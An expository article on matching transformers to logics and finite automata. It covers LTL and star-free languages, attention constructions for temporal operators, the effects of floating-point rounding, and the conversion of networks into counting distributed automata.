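# Characterising what transformers can compute by matching them to logics and finite automata

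## Transformers, logics and automata as recognisers

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a vector of numbers for each one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Since about 2019, theoretical computer scientists have studied what transformers can compute by treating them as recognisers, which accept or reject each input string and so define the set of strings they accept. Some results show that a precisely defined kind of transformer can recognise a set of strings if and only if some formula of a particular logic defines that set. Other results match transformers with a class of finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states.

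Much of the earlier work compared transformers with Boolean circuits instead. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), circuits resemble transformers more obviously, since both compute in a bounded number of parallel stages, but logics are easier to adjust. One can add or remove a quantifier, or limit the number of variables, until the logic fits the network exactly.

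### One layer of a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard definition of a transformer. An embedding first maps each token to a vector of d numbers. Many models also add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the token's position, but several of the exact matches with logics are for models without one. A fixed number of layers follow, each mapping a sequence of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ to another sequence of n vectors.

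The first part of a layer is attention. Three matrices, whose entries the model learns in training, turn each vector xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Position i then computes a score for every position j, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d′

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d′ is the length of the key vectors. The middle line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If position i can attend to only two positions, with scores 0 and ln 3, the exponentials are 1 and 3 and the weights are ¼ and ¾. This is called soft attention. Theorists also study hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions receive any weight. A layer may run several copies of the calculation, called heads, in parallel. Another matrix maps each head's result back to length d.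 The layer adds up these results and then adds the original xᵢ, a step called the residual connection.

The second part is a feedforward network, which acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces every negative entry with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant vector. Another residual connection adds the input back. So only attention passes information from one position to another, and the proofs that link transformers to logic rely on this division throughout.

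Practical models also rescale their vectors between these steps, an operation called layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out and warn that it can change expressive power drastically, depending on how one models it. It does not change expressive power in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026), where the network computes with rounded floating-point numbers.

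### Three architectures, and how each gives a verdict

In an encoder-only model such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. In a decoder-only model such as GPT or Claude, a mask hides later positions. The usual mask lets each position attend to itself and to earlier positions. Much of the theory instead uses strict future masking, under which position i attends only to positions j < i, so the sums above run over j = 1, …, i − 1. An encoder–decoder model, the original 2017 design, combines the two kinds of network. The encoder processes the input without a mask, and the decoder processes the output so far with a mask. The decoder also has a cross-attention step, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder.

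Masking matters because nothing else in the definition so far depends on order. Lin and Barcelo (2025) point out in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that a transformer with neither a mask nor positional encodings gives the same output for a string and every reordering of it, so it cannot distinguish ab from ba.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, make the network accept or reject an input by appending an end-of-string symbol and mapping the last layer's vector at that symbol to a single number. The network accepts if the number is positive. Kolaitis and Sengupta convert the number to a probability and accept if it is at least one half, so the two rules differ only when the number is exactly zero. For encoder–decoder models, Ahvonen and colleagues use a rule closer to practice, in which the model generates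 tokens one at a time and accepts if a designated token ever appears.

The language of a recogniser is the set of strings it accepts, and any set of strings is a language. A text generator that outputs one next token for each string can also be described using languages, one per token, where each token's language is the set of strings after which the model outputs it. Lin and Barcelo use this observation to connect language models with formal language theory.

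### Strings as graphs, and the automata that read them

Ahvonen and colleagues treat a string of n tokens as a word-shaped graph with vertices 1 to n, each labelled with its token, and an edge from each vertex to the next. The string aba becomes three vertices labelled a, b, a, with edges 1 → 2 → 3. Following the edges gives the order "earlier than". Logicians often record the same facts as a list of relations: the positions {1, 2, 3}, their order, the set {1, 3} of positions with an a, and the set {2} of positions with a b. The graph is convenient because networks and formulas can both be evaluated on it. A transformer has a vector at every vertex, a formula is true or false at every vertex, and a mask determines which vertices can influence which.

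A deterministic finite automaton goes through the string from left to right. It consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of a current state and a symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state. Consider the language of strings in which an a occurs before some b, with other symbols allowed anywhere. Three states suffice, and the automaton starts in state 0 and accepts in state 2:

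| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Next state on any other symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no a so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: an a, but no b after it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2: an a and a later b | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, those that a regular expression can describe. Regular expressions build languages out of single symbols by union, concatenation (placing one string after another) and the Kleene star, which allows any number of repetitions. If we add complement (all strings not in a given language) and remove the star, the resulting expressions describe the star-free languages. The running example is star-free. The complement of the empty language, written ∅ᶜ, contains every string, so the expression ∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ b ∅ᶜ describes it.

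Some languages that seem to need a star can be described without one. An example is the set of strings over the alphabet {a, b} that consist of zero or more copies of ab. These are exactly the strings that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb, and each of those conditions has a star-free expression. However, no star-free expression describes parity, the language of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, even though an automaton with only two states recognises it.

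### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of statements about positions in a string. Its simplest formulas are the symbols themselves: the formula a is true at position i if the token there is an a. One combines formulas with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators that refer to other positions. In the version that Li and Cotterell use, these are:

- P φ is true at i if φ is true at some position j < i.
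- F φ is true at i if φ is true at some position j > i.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some j < i and φ is true at every position strictly between j and i.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is the mirror image of S, with j > i.

A string of length n satisfies a formula that refers to the past if the formula is true at position n + 1, just after the last token. In a transformer, the end-of-string symbol occupies this position, and the network accepts or rejects the string there.

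The formula for "an a occurs before some b" is P(b ∧ P a), which means that there is a b at some earlier position and an a before that b. The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The table below shows the evaluation on the string bacb, and its last row gives the state that the automaton has reached just before each position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | c | b | |
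| P a | false | false | true | true | true |
| b ∧ P a | false | false | false | true | false |
| P(b ∧ P a) | false | false | false | false | true |
| Automaton state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The formula is true at position 5, so the string belongs to the language. The automaton is in state 0 where P a is false, in state 1 where P a is true but P(b ∧ P a) is false, and in state 2 where both are true. For this language, the state and the truth values of the two formulas determine each other.

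The example needs only P, but S can express more than P. With three symbols a, b and c, the formula b S a defines the strings that end in an a followed by nothing but b's. S can also define P, since P φ means the same as "true since φ", and S alone gives all of LTL. Definitions vary between papers, which matters when comparing theorems. *On the expressive power of temporal logic*, by Cohen, Perrin and Pin, lets "at some earlier position" include the present one and evaluates formulas about the future at the first token. The strict reading above suits a strict mask, which also leaves out the present position.

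### The classical equivalences

First-order logic over strings has variables for positions and can compare them with <. The running example becomes ∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ a(x) ∧ b(y)). Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that LTL and first-order logic define the same languages. Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert showed in 1971 that the first-order definable languages are exactly the star-free ones. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger had characterised the star-free languages algebraically in 1965. In terms of automata, his condition is that the smallest automaton for the language is aperiodic. An automaton is aperiodic if for every string u there is a number k such that reading u k times has the same effect on every state as reading it k + 1 times. The automaton for the running example meets this condition with k = 2. The parity automaton does not, because every further 1 flips its state. Cohen and colleagues note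 that an algorithm can therefore decide whether a given regular language is definable in LTL, by computing the smallest automaton and testing whether it is aperiodic.

One direction of Kamp's theorem is much easier to prove than the other. Translating LTL into first-order logic means rewriting each operator by its definition, so that P φ becomes "there is a y < x at which φ holds". The other direction has to replace a formula with many variables by one that is evaluated at a single position. Even the proof that Rabinovich (2014) offers as a simple one, in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem*, needs a special normal form and several pages to show that negation preserves it. Equivalent formulas can also differ greatly in size. Rabinovich recalls that, for a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, some first-order formulas have no LTL equivalent smaller than that tower in their own length.

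Transformer theorists use these existing equivalences in their proofs. If they show that a kind of transformer can simulate every operator of LTL, it follows that such transformers can recognise every star-free language.

### What an exact match consists of

Two classes of devices have the same expressive power if every device in each class has an equivalent in the other. Recognisers are equivalent if they accept the same strings. A proof that a class of transformers matches a logic therefore consists of two translations, one from any transformer in the class to a formula and one from any formula of the logic to a transformer. A proof that also covers automata can use three translations in a cycle, as Ahvonen and colleagues do: from formula to transformer, from transformer to automaton, and from automaton back to formula.

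If every transformer of some kind has an equivalent formula, the logic is an upper bound, and no choice of weights will make such a transformer recognise a language that the logic cannot define. If every formula has an equivalent transformer, the logic is a lower bound, and suitable weights exist for each definable language, though training may not find them. An exact match requires both bounds for the same kind of transformer. The survey by Strobl and colleagues lists one logic, with counting, addition and remainders, as both an upper and a lower bound, based on a 2023 paper by David Chiang, Peter Cholak and Anand Pillay. However, the upper bound holds for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, while the lower bound relies on arbitrary precision, so the two bounds do not give an exact match for either kind.

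Li and Cotterell closed such a gap. Andy Yang and David Chiang had shown that C-RASP, a small programming language that counts earlier positions, is an upper bound for fixed-precision transformers with soft attention and strict future masking. Li and Cotterell replaced this bound with a much weaker logic, the fragment of LTL whose only temporal operator is P, and proved that this fragment is also a lower bound. These transformers can therefore recognise the running example, but not every star-free language.

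### Why one network has to handle every length

All these statements concern a single network with fixed weights that correctly accepts or rejects strings of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that input length is not a parameter of a transformer, just as it is not a parameter of a finite automaton.

Without this requirement, the theory becomes uninformative. If one caps the length, every language becomes finite. Every finite language is star-free, since one can list its strings, so parity up to length 50 and the running example up to length 50 fall into the same class. If one instead allows a separate device for each length, the devices become too powerful. Strobl and colleagues give the standard example from circuit theory, in which circuits can recognise any set of strings made up only of 1s, even a set that no computer program can decide. There is just one such string of each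 length, so for each length one can supply a circuit that always answers yes or one that always answers no, whichever is right. Each circuit is trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the right one for each length.

An obvious objection to theorems about unbounded strings is that they seem irrelevant to real models. A deployed transformer has a finite context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example), so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a lookup table could in principle replace it.

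Strobl and colleagues reply that the cap keeps rising with practical needs, and that some of the theoretical limits already appear at modest lengths. For example, there are theoretical reasons to think that transformers cannot recognise parity, and in experiments by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues in 2020 they failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The point about modest lengths is the stronger of the two, because a growing window is still finite. A lookup table is not a real alternative either, because it would need about 10¹⁵ entries for bit strings of length 50 alone, and the question is whether the network has a rule that replaces the table.

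Training practice also supports the unbounded view. In the problem described by *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), a model learns from a finite sample of strings of bounded length and must then process strings of any length. The question of how long the training strings must be before correctness on them guarantees correctness on all longer strings makes sense only if longer strings always exist. Another way to meet the objection is to treat the window as a resource that grows while the model stays the same, as theorists do with a computer's memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) does this for models that may write intermediate tokens before they answer. With a window of length s(n) on inputs of length n, a transformer with a fixed total number of bits can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of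 a computer, can solve in memory of order s(n).

The objection still has some force, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) quantify it in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They study transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for these transformers to recognise all regular languages at all lengths, but a fixed number is enough up to a given length. By their construction, 32 layers handle any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers handle strings of up to about 440,000, or four more layers for each doubling of the length. A proof that no transformer of some kind can recognise a language therefore does not establish the length at which a particular one will start to fail.

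## How a transformer evaluates a logical formula

To translate a formula into a transformer, one chooses the weights so that the network computes the truth value of every part of the formula, called a subformula, at every position, starting with the smallest subformulas. The running example, P(b ∧ P a), has five subformulas: a, b, P a, b ∧ P a, and the formula itself.

### One column for each subformula

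The vectors at a given layer, written as the rows of a table, form the feature matrix. Each subformula gets its own column of this matrix, which holds 1 at the positions where the subformula is true and 0 where it is false. Li and Cotterell add a column that is always 1, for use as a constant. For the string bacb, and leaving out the columns for c and the end-of-string symbol, the network should end up with this matrix:

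| Position | Constant | a | b | P a | b ∧ P a | P(b ∧ P a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (c) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The embedding fills in the first three columns, which depend only on the token, and sets the others to 0. Later layers fill those in from left to right.

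"Not" and "and" concern a single position, so the feedforward networks can compute them. If x and y are the truth values of two subformulas at some position, then:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At position 4, b and P a are both 1, so the second formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At position 1, only b is true, so the result is 0. Where neither is true, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. "Or" can be built from the other two operations or computed directly as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

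The feedforward network writes its result into an empty column and outputs 0 in all the others. The residual connection then adds the old matrix back, so the earlier columns keep their values. The network can also clear a scratch column holding x for reuse by outputting −x there, since the residual connection then gives −x + x = 0. When a layer doesn't need attention, Li and Cotterell set its attention matrices to zero so that attention adds nothing.

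Their model also includes layer normalisation, which would rescale the 1s. They therefore give every column a mirror column with the opposite sign, which keeps the mean of each vector at zero. They then use a result by David Chiang and Peter Cholak to argue that suitable normalisation parameters cancel the rescaling. After the last layer, the network reads the column for the whole formula at the end-of-string symbol and accepts if the value there is 1.

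### "At some earlier position"

The operator P depends on information from other positions, so attention computes it. Once the column for φ is complete, the network can compute P φ. Li and Cotterell choose the weights so that position i gives an earlier position j the score 0 if φ is true at j, and −∞ if it is false. They do this by giving every query an infinite entry in the coordinate for φ, and every key the truth value of φ minus 1, which is 0 or −1.

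The exponential of 0 is 1 and the exponential of −∞ is 0, so if φ is true at ℓ earlier positions, each of them gets weight 1/ℓ and every other position gets weight 0. The value vectors copy the column for φ, so attention adds up ℓ terms of 1/ℓ · 1 and outputs 1. In the string bacb, for example, position 5 computes P b by giving weight ½ to each of positions 1 and 4. If φ is true at no earlier position, the output should be 0, but the softmax would have to divide zero by zero. Ahvonen and colleagues stipulate that the softmax outputs zeros in this case, which arises at the first decoder position in their encoder–decoder models.

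The infinite query is a convenience, and a large finite number M would work as well. The scores would then be 0 and −M, and the exponential of −M rounds to zero. Using M also avoids the product ∞ · 0, which has no numerical value under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic.

Ahvonen and colleagues use a simpler head, with all queries and keys equal to zero. Every earlier position then has the same score, whether or not φ is true there, so the head outputs the proportion of earlier positions that satisfy φ. For P a at position 5 of bacb, this is ¼. The network must then turn every positive proportion into 1 while keeping 0 at 0. With exact real numbers, a feedforward network with ReLU cannot do this for strings of every length, because its output changes continuously with its input and the positive proportions can be arbitrarily close to 0.

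*Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) shows that rounded numbers make it possible to map 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1 using ReLU. A format with finitely many numbers has a smallest positive number, f. For any x that is zero or positive, ReLU(f − x) is f if x = 0, and 0 otherwise. Applying the function again gives 0 if x = 0, and f otherwise. Scaling f up to 1 can then take two multiplications, because 1/f may be larger than the largest number in the format.

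### Weights that round to zero

P also runs into trouble under fixed precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) pointed out in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that attention weights add up to 1, so each weight shrinks as more positions share the attention equally. A weight below f/2 rounds to 0. At most 2/f weights can be f/2 or larger, so only a bounded number of positions can have any influence, however long the string is. If attention spreads evenly over more than 2/f positions, every weight rounds to 0.

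Li and Cotterell call the largest possible number of non-zero attention weights the maximum attention span. If φ is true at more earlier positions than this span, the head for P φ outputs 0, as it would if φ had never been true, so the construction fails on such strings.

Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that uniform attention works over up to about 2²⁶ tokens (67 million) in the standard 16-bit format, and up to 2¹³⁴ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range. In an 8-bit format, they put the limit at about 2,048 tokens, which is well within the context windows of current models. Any finite limit, however, invalidates a theorem that needs uniform attention to work on strings of every length.

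Earlier proofs avoided the problem by assuming precision that is unlimited or grows with the string length n. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) keeps precision fixed for most quantities but does not round those that grow like n or shrink like 1/n.

### Li and Cotterell's repair

Li and Cotterell keep the precision fixed and add a second layer. They use the fact that the faulty head is still right when φ has been true only a few times. Let N be the attention span, and number the positions where φ is true m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. The repair has four steps:

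1. The first attention layer tries to compute P φ. Its output is 1 at positions with between 1 and N earlier occurrences of φ, and 0 at all others, including those with more than N.
2. The feedforward network computes "φ and the first attempt". The result is 1 at m₂, …, mₙ₊₁ with n = N, and nowhere else. At m₁ there is no earlier occurrence, and beyond the last of these positions the first attempt has failed.
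3. The second attention layer looks for an earlier 1 in this new column. The column never contains more than N of them, so the weights do not vanish, and the output is correctly 1 at every position after m₂.
4. The feedforward network combines the outputs of the two attention layers with "or".

The column from step 2 represents φ ∧ P φ, "φ is true here and was true before". Step 3 therefore computes P(φ ∧ P φ), which is true when φ has been true at least twice. The first layer gives the right answer if φ has been true exactly once, since a span of one position is enough, and the second layer gives it if φ has been true twice or more.

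Li and Cotterell illustrate this with a span of one position. A toy format whose only non-negative values are 0, 1 and ∞ produces such a span, because two equal scores give the denominator 1 + 1 = ∞, and 1/∞ = 0. In their example, φ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5. Bold marks the wrong values.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P φ, first attempt | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
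| φ and the first attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| P(φ ∧ P φ), second layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First attempt or second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error in the third row is useful because the first layer fails after N occurrences, so the second layer never has more than N positions to attend to. A correct column for φ ∧ P φ would also have a 1 at position 5, and in a longer string the number of 1s would keep growing until the second layer failed too.

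Each P in a formula thus takes two layers. The network for P(b ∧ P a) has five layers: two for the inner P, one for "and", and two for the outer P. The number of layers depends on the formula and not on the string, so one network handles strings of every length. The same construction works for any formula whose only temporal operator is P, which proves the lower bound in Li and Cotterell's exact match. The proof shows that such networks exist by setting every weight by hand.

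Whether P needs a repair depends on when rounding happens. Merrill and Sabharwal compute the weights exactly and round them at the end. Ahvonen and colleagues round after every operation, as a processor does, including each addition in the softmax denominator. With this rounding, a sum of 1s eventually stops increasing, so the weights never shrink to zero and their single head for P works at every length. Li and Cotterell's second layer would then be unnecessary, though it would do no harm.

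The order in which a network adds floating-point numbers can change what it can compute. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, study attention that adds its terms from left to right. The rounding errors then depend on the order of the terms, and a network can use these errors to detect much of the order of its input tokens without a mask or positional encoding. Ahvonen and colleagues rule this out by always adding numbers in increasing order of size.

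### Counting by underflow

An encoder-only transformer has no mask, so its attention does not distinguish earlier positions from later ones. The operator its attention can compute is the counting global modality, "at least k positions anywhere in the string satisfy φ", which has the same truth value at every position.

A transformer with exact arithmetic, no mask and no positional encodings cannot express "at least two positions have an a". Writing a string twice in a row halves every attention weight and doubles the number of terms, so all the weighted sums stay the same and the network cannot distinguish a from aa. Ahvonen and colleagues overcome this limitation by using underflow, which rounds results to zero when they are too small for the number format.

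Near zero, the numbers in a floating-point format are 0, f, 2f, 3f and so on. In the standard 16-bit format f is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. A result between 0 and f rounds to the nearer of the two. A result of exactly f/2 rounds to 0, because under the standard rule a tie goes to the number whose last binary digit is 0.

Suppose now that φ is true at ℓ positions and that k is even. An attention head gives each of these positions the weight 1/ℓ, much as before. Its value vectors contain (k/2) · f where φ is true, and 0 elsewhere. Each of the ℓ positions then contributes the product

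(1/ℓ) · (k/2) · f

which is at most f/2 exactly when 1/ℓ ≤ 1/k, that is, when ℓ ≥ k. So the products round to zero if φ is true at k or more positions, and remain positive if it is true at fewer. For k = 4 the value is 2f:

| ℓ | Weight | Exact product | Rounded product | Sum of the ℓ products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2f | 2f | 2f |
| 2 | 1/2 | f | f | 2f |
| 3 | about 1/3 | about 0.67f | f | 3f |
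| 4 | 1/4 | 0.5f | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | about 1/5 | about 0.4f | 0 | 0 |

The output is positive with three satisfying positions and zero with four. It depends on ℓ only because of rounding error. Without rounding, the last column would be 2f in every row, since ℓ products of 2f/ℓ always add up to 2f. The construction therefore requires the processor to round each product before adding it to the others. If the processor kept the products at higher precision until after the addition, the output would be 2f every time.

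The full proof must handle several exceptions. For example, the output is also zero when φ is false at every position, so a second head attends equally to all positions to check that φ is true at least once.

A subtler problem arises because Ahvonen and colleagues take both the queries and the keys of the first head from the column for φ. Only the positions where φ is true attend specifically to the positions where φ is true. The others spread their attention evenly over the whole string. In a string of ten tokens with φ true at three, each of the other seven positions computes 1/10 · 2f = 0.2f, which rounds to 0 and wrongly indicates that the count has reached 4. Another layer corrects this by checking whether the first head gave a positive output at any position. The count has reached k if φ is true somewhere and no position has a positive output. In their later work on encoder–decoder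 models, Ahvonen and colleagues instead take the queries for cross-attention from the constant column, so every position attends to the positions where φ is true without this correction.

Some values of k need extra work because 1/k is also rounded. In the common 32-bit format, 1/10 rounds to slightly more than a tenth. For k = 10 and ℓ = 10, the product is slightly more than f/2 and rounds up to f, so the output reaches zero only at ℓ = 11. However, when ℓ is 8, 9 or 10, each product rounds to exactly f, and the sums are 8f, 9f and 10f. The network can therefore combine tests for "at least 8" and "at least 11" with a check for the value 10f. For odd k, the format cannot represent (k/2) · f, and the proof works from k − 1 with similar corrections.

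Ahvonen and colleagues also choose the number format to suit the formula. If K is the largest count in the formula, the format must represent every whole number up to K exactly and round the fractions 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/K to different numbers. They prove that each formula has an equivalent network, with weights set by hand, in some sufficiently precise format. A formula with a large enough K may have no such network if the format is fixed in advance, for example at 16 bits.

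## How rounding turns a transformer into a finite automaton

So far, each network has been built from a formula. The next translation in Ahvonen and colleagues' cycle turns an arbitrary transformer into an automaton, which raises two obstacles. With exact arithmetic, the vectors inside a network can take infinitely many values, but an automaton has finitely many states. Attention also adds up one term for every visible position, and the number of positions has no limit. Rounding removes both obstacles, though it is less obvious why it removes the second.

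### Floating-point formats

The format F(p, q) stores each number in p + q + 1 bits. One bit gives the sign, the next q bits are a whole number e called the exponent, and the last p bits are a whole number s called the significand. Together they stand for

± (s / 2^(p−1)) · 2^(e−c), where c = 2^(q−1) − 1

The significand must start with a 1 unless the exponent is 0, so no number except zero has two representations. The format also includes ∞, −∞ and NaN ("not a number"), which represents undefined results such as ∞/∞.

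In the tiny format F(2, 2), the positive finite numbers are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The gaps between them widen from 0.25 to 2. Each arithmetic operation rounds its exact result to the nearest number in the format, with ties going to an even last digit as before. Processors only approximate the exponential function, but the proof works for any fixed rule that maps each number in the format to a number in the format.

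A vector of d such numbers is a string of d(p + q + 1) bits, so it has finitely many possible values, which removes the first obstacle.

### Sums that stop changing

The widening gaps remove the second obstacle. In their paper on graph transformers, Ahvonen and colleagues give the example of adding 0.25 repeatedly in F(2, 2). The total goes through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The next exact total, 1.25, lies halfway between 1.0 and 1.5, and the tie rounds to 1.0. The sum is now saturated, so neither the fifth 0.25 nor any later one changes it.

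The general result concerns multisets, which record how often each item occurs. Capping a multiset at k means lowering every count above k to k. In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) proved that every format has a number k such that capping a multiset of numbers at k never changes its sum. This requires that the numbers are added in increasing order, so that equal numbers come next to each other.

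To prove this, suppose we repeatedly add the same positive number f to the running total. Each addition either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Once an addition leaves it unchanged, every later one does too, because it repeats the same calculation. The format contains only finitely many numbers, so the total must stop changing after at most that many additions. The same argument works for negative numbers, with the total falling instead of rising.

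The number of additions depends on the starting total. If the total starts at −1.5 instead of 0, it reaches 1.0 after nine additions of 0.25. Ahvonen and colleagues also derive a sharper bound that covers every starting point. For a binary format with p significant digits, the bound is 7 · 2^(p−1), or 7,168 for the standard 16-bit format, which has 11 significant digits. They suspect that a smaller bound would also hold.

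Particular sums often stop changing sooner. If a processor adds 1s one at a time, the total stops at 2,048 in the standard 16-bit format, at 256 in bfloat16 and at 16,777,216 in the common 32-bit format.

### One attention layer, step by step

Suppose that the state of every vertex is its current vector, as a string of bits. The new vector that an attention layer computes at vertex i then depends only on the state of i and on the k-capped multiset of states at the positions visible from i. To see why, we can follow the calculation:

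1. The query, key and value at a vertex depend only on that vertex's state.
2. The score of position j is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d′. The dot product has d′ terms however long the string is, so the score depends only on the states of i and j.
3. The softmax first subtracts the highest score from all the others, which prevents overflow. The highest score depends on which states are present, but not on how often each occurs.
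4. The denominator adds one exponential for each visible position. Here the number of terms does grow with the string, and the saturation result applies. The denominator depends on how often each exponential occurs, but only up to k.
5. The weight of position j is its exponential divided by the denominator.
6. Each coordinate of the output is a sum of weights times values, again with one term for each visible position. Each term depends on the states of i and j and on the denominator. By saturation, the sum depends on how often each term occurs only up to k.

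Different states can produce the same term, but capping each state's count at k still preserves enough information. If any state that produces a given term occurs at least k times, the term does too. If all of them occur fewer than k times, the capped multiset contains their exact counts.

A layer has a fixed number of heads, and combining their results and adding the old vector involve only vertex i. A single automaton transition can therefore replace the whole attention layer.

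In exact arithmetic, the head described earlier that gives every visible position a score of 0 outputs the proportion of a's. In F(2, 2), its denominator is a sum of 1s that stops growing at 4, because 5 rounds back to 4. With four or more visible positions, every weight is therefore 0.25, and the head adds 0.25 for each a, as in the example above.

| Visible positions | Number of a's | Exact proportion | Output in F(2, 2) |
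|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

For strings with four or more positions, length makes no difference. The output is the number of a's, capped at 4, divided by 4.

Feedforward layers are simpler because each vertex's new vector depends only on its old one. The automaton can therefore use a look-up table with one row for each possible vector. If each vector holds two numbers in F(2, 2), it has 10 bits, so the table has at most 1,024 rows. The network's weights are needed only to fill in the table, which then replaces all the arithmetic.

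### The distributed automaton

Ahvonen and colleagues call the resulting device a counting past-global distributed automaton, or CPG-automaton. It runs on a word-shaped graph that joins the two strings of an encoder–decoder model. The encoder's input forms the prefix. The suffix begins at a vertex i₀ with a special beginning-of-string token, BOS, and continues with the decoder's other tokens. The automaton has five components:

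- Q is a finite set of states, all of them bit strings of the same length.
- π is the initialising function, which gives each vertex a first state based on its token.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and two k-capped multisets of states, and returns a new state.
- R is the output round.
- B is the output length.

Write xᵢ(t) for the state of vertex i after t rounds, {{…}} for a multiset and |ₖ for capping at k. Then:

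xᵢ(0) = π(token at i)

xᵢ(t + 1) = δ( xᵢ(t), {{xⱼ(t) : j < i₀}}|ₖ, {{xⱼ(t) : i₀ ≤ j < i}}|ₖ )

The first multiset covers the whole prefix, and the second covers the earlier part of the suffix. All vertices update at the same time and stop after round R. The output at a suffix vertex is the first B bits of its state, so B = 1 gives a yes-or-no answer.

The encoder's self-attention and the decoder's cross-attention both use the first multiset, and the decoder's masked self-attention uses the second. If the prefix is empty, only the second matters, as in a decoder-only model.

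The number of rounds follows from counting sublayers. An encoder layer takes two rounds, one for attention and one for the feedforward network. A decoder layer takes three, because it has two kinds of attention. The final linear map takes one more. With N₁ encoder layers and N₂ decoder layers, the output round is therefore

R = 2N₁ + 3N₂ + 1

The original 2017 transformer had six layers of each kind, which gives 31 rounds for strings of every length. Extra bits in each state count the rounds so that δ applies the right sublayer in each one. The suffix vertices keep their states during the encoder's rounds, as the prefix vertices do during the decoder's. Most suffix vertices have a nonempty second multiset, which δ uses to distinguish them from prefix vertices. The exception is the BOS vertex, which π can mark with its own bit.

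This automaton adapts an earlier one, from Ahvonen and colleagues' work on graph neural networks, in which each vertex receives states only from its neighbours. The earlier automaton has no fixed output round. It can run forever, and it accepts at a vertex if that vertex ever reaches an accepting state.

### The order of the additions

The saturation result assumes that sums run in increasing order of value. Some assumption about order is necessary, because floating-point addition is not associative. Ahvonen and colleagues give an example in F(3, 3), where (1 + 4) + 5 = 5 + 5 = 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) = 1 + 8 = 8, since 9 is not in the format and rounds to 8. If terms were added in order of position, the sequence 1, 4, 5 would give 10 and the sequence 4, 5, 1 would give 8. Both sequences have the same capped multiset, so it could not determine the result.

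Ahvonen and colleagues justify adding terms in increasing order partly by accuracy. This is reasonable for the softmax denominator, whose terms are never negative, because small terms can accumulate before a large one is added. The weighted sum can also have negative terms, and increasing order then puts the negative terms of largest magnitude first. In F(2, 3), adding −4, −1, 1 and 4 in that order gives 1 instead of 0, because −5 rounds to −4. The proof does not depend on accuracy and would work with any rule that orders the terms by their values alone and keeps equal numbers together.

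Sorting the terms by value is an idealisation, since real processors do not usually do it. A graphics processor typically splits a long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the partial totals, so the order depends on the terms' positions and on how the software divides the work. Adding in blocks can also delay saturation. If a processor adds 4,096 ones in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, the 16-bit total is 4,096, not 2,048. Many processors also keep totals in 32 bits when the terms have only 16. Ahvonen and colleagues note that an implementation would naturally add in the order it stores the vertices, but they reject that order because the output could then differ between two copies of the same graph.

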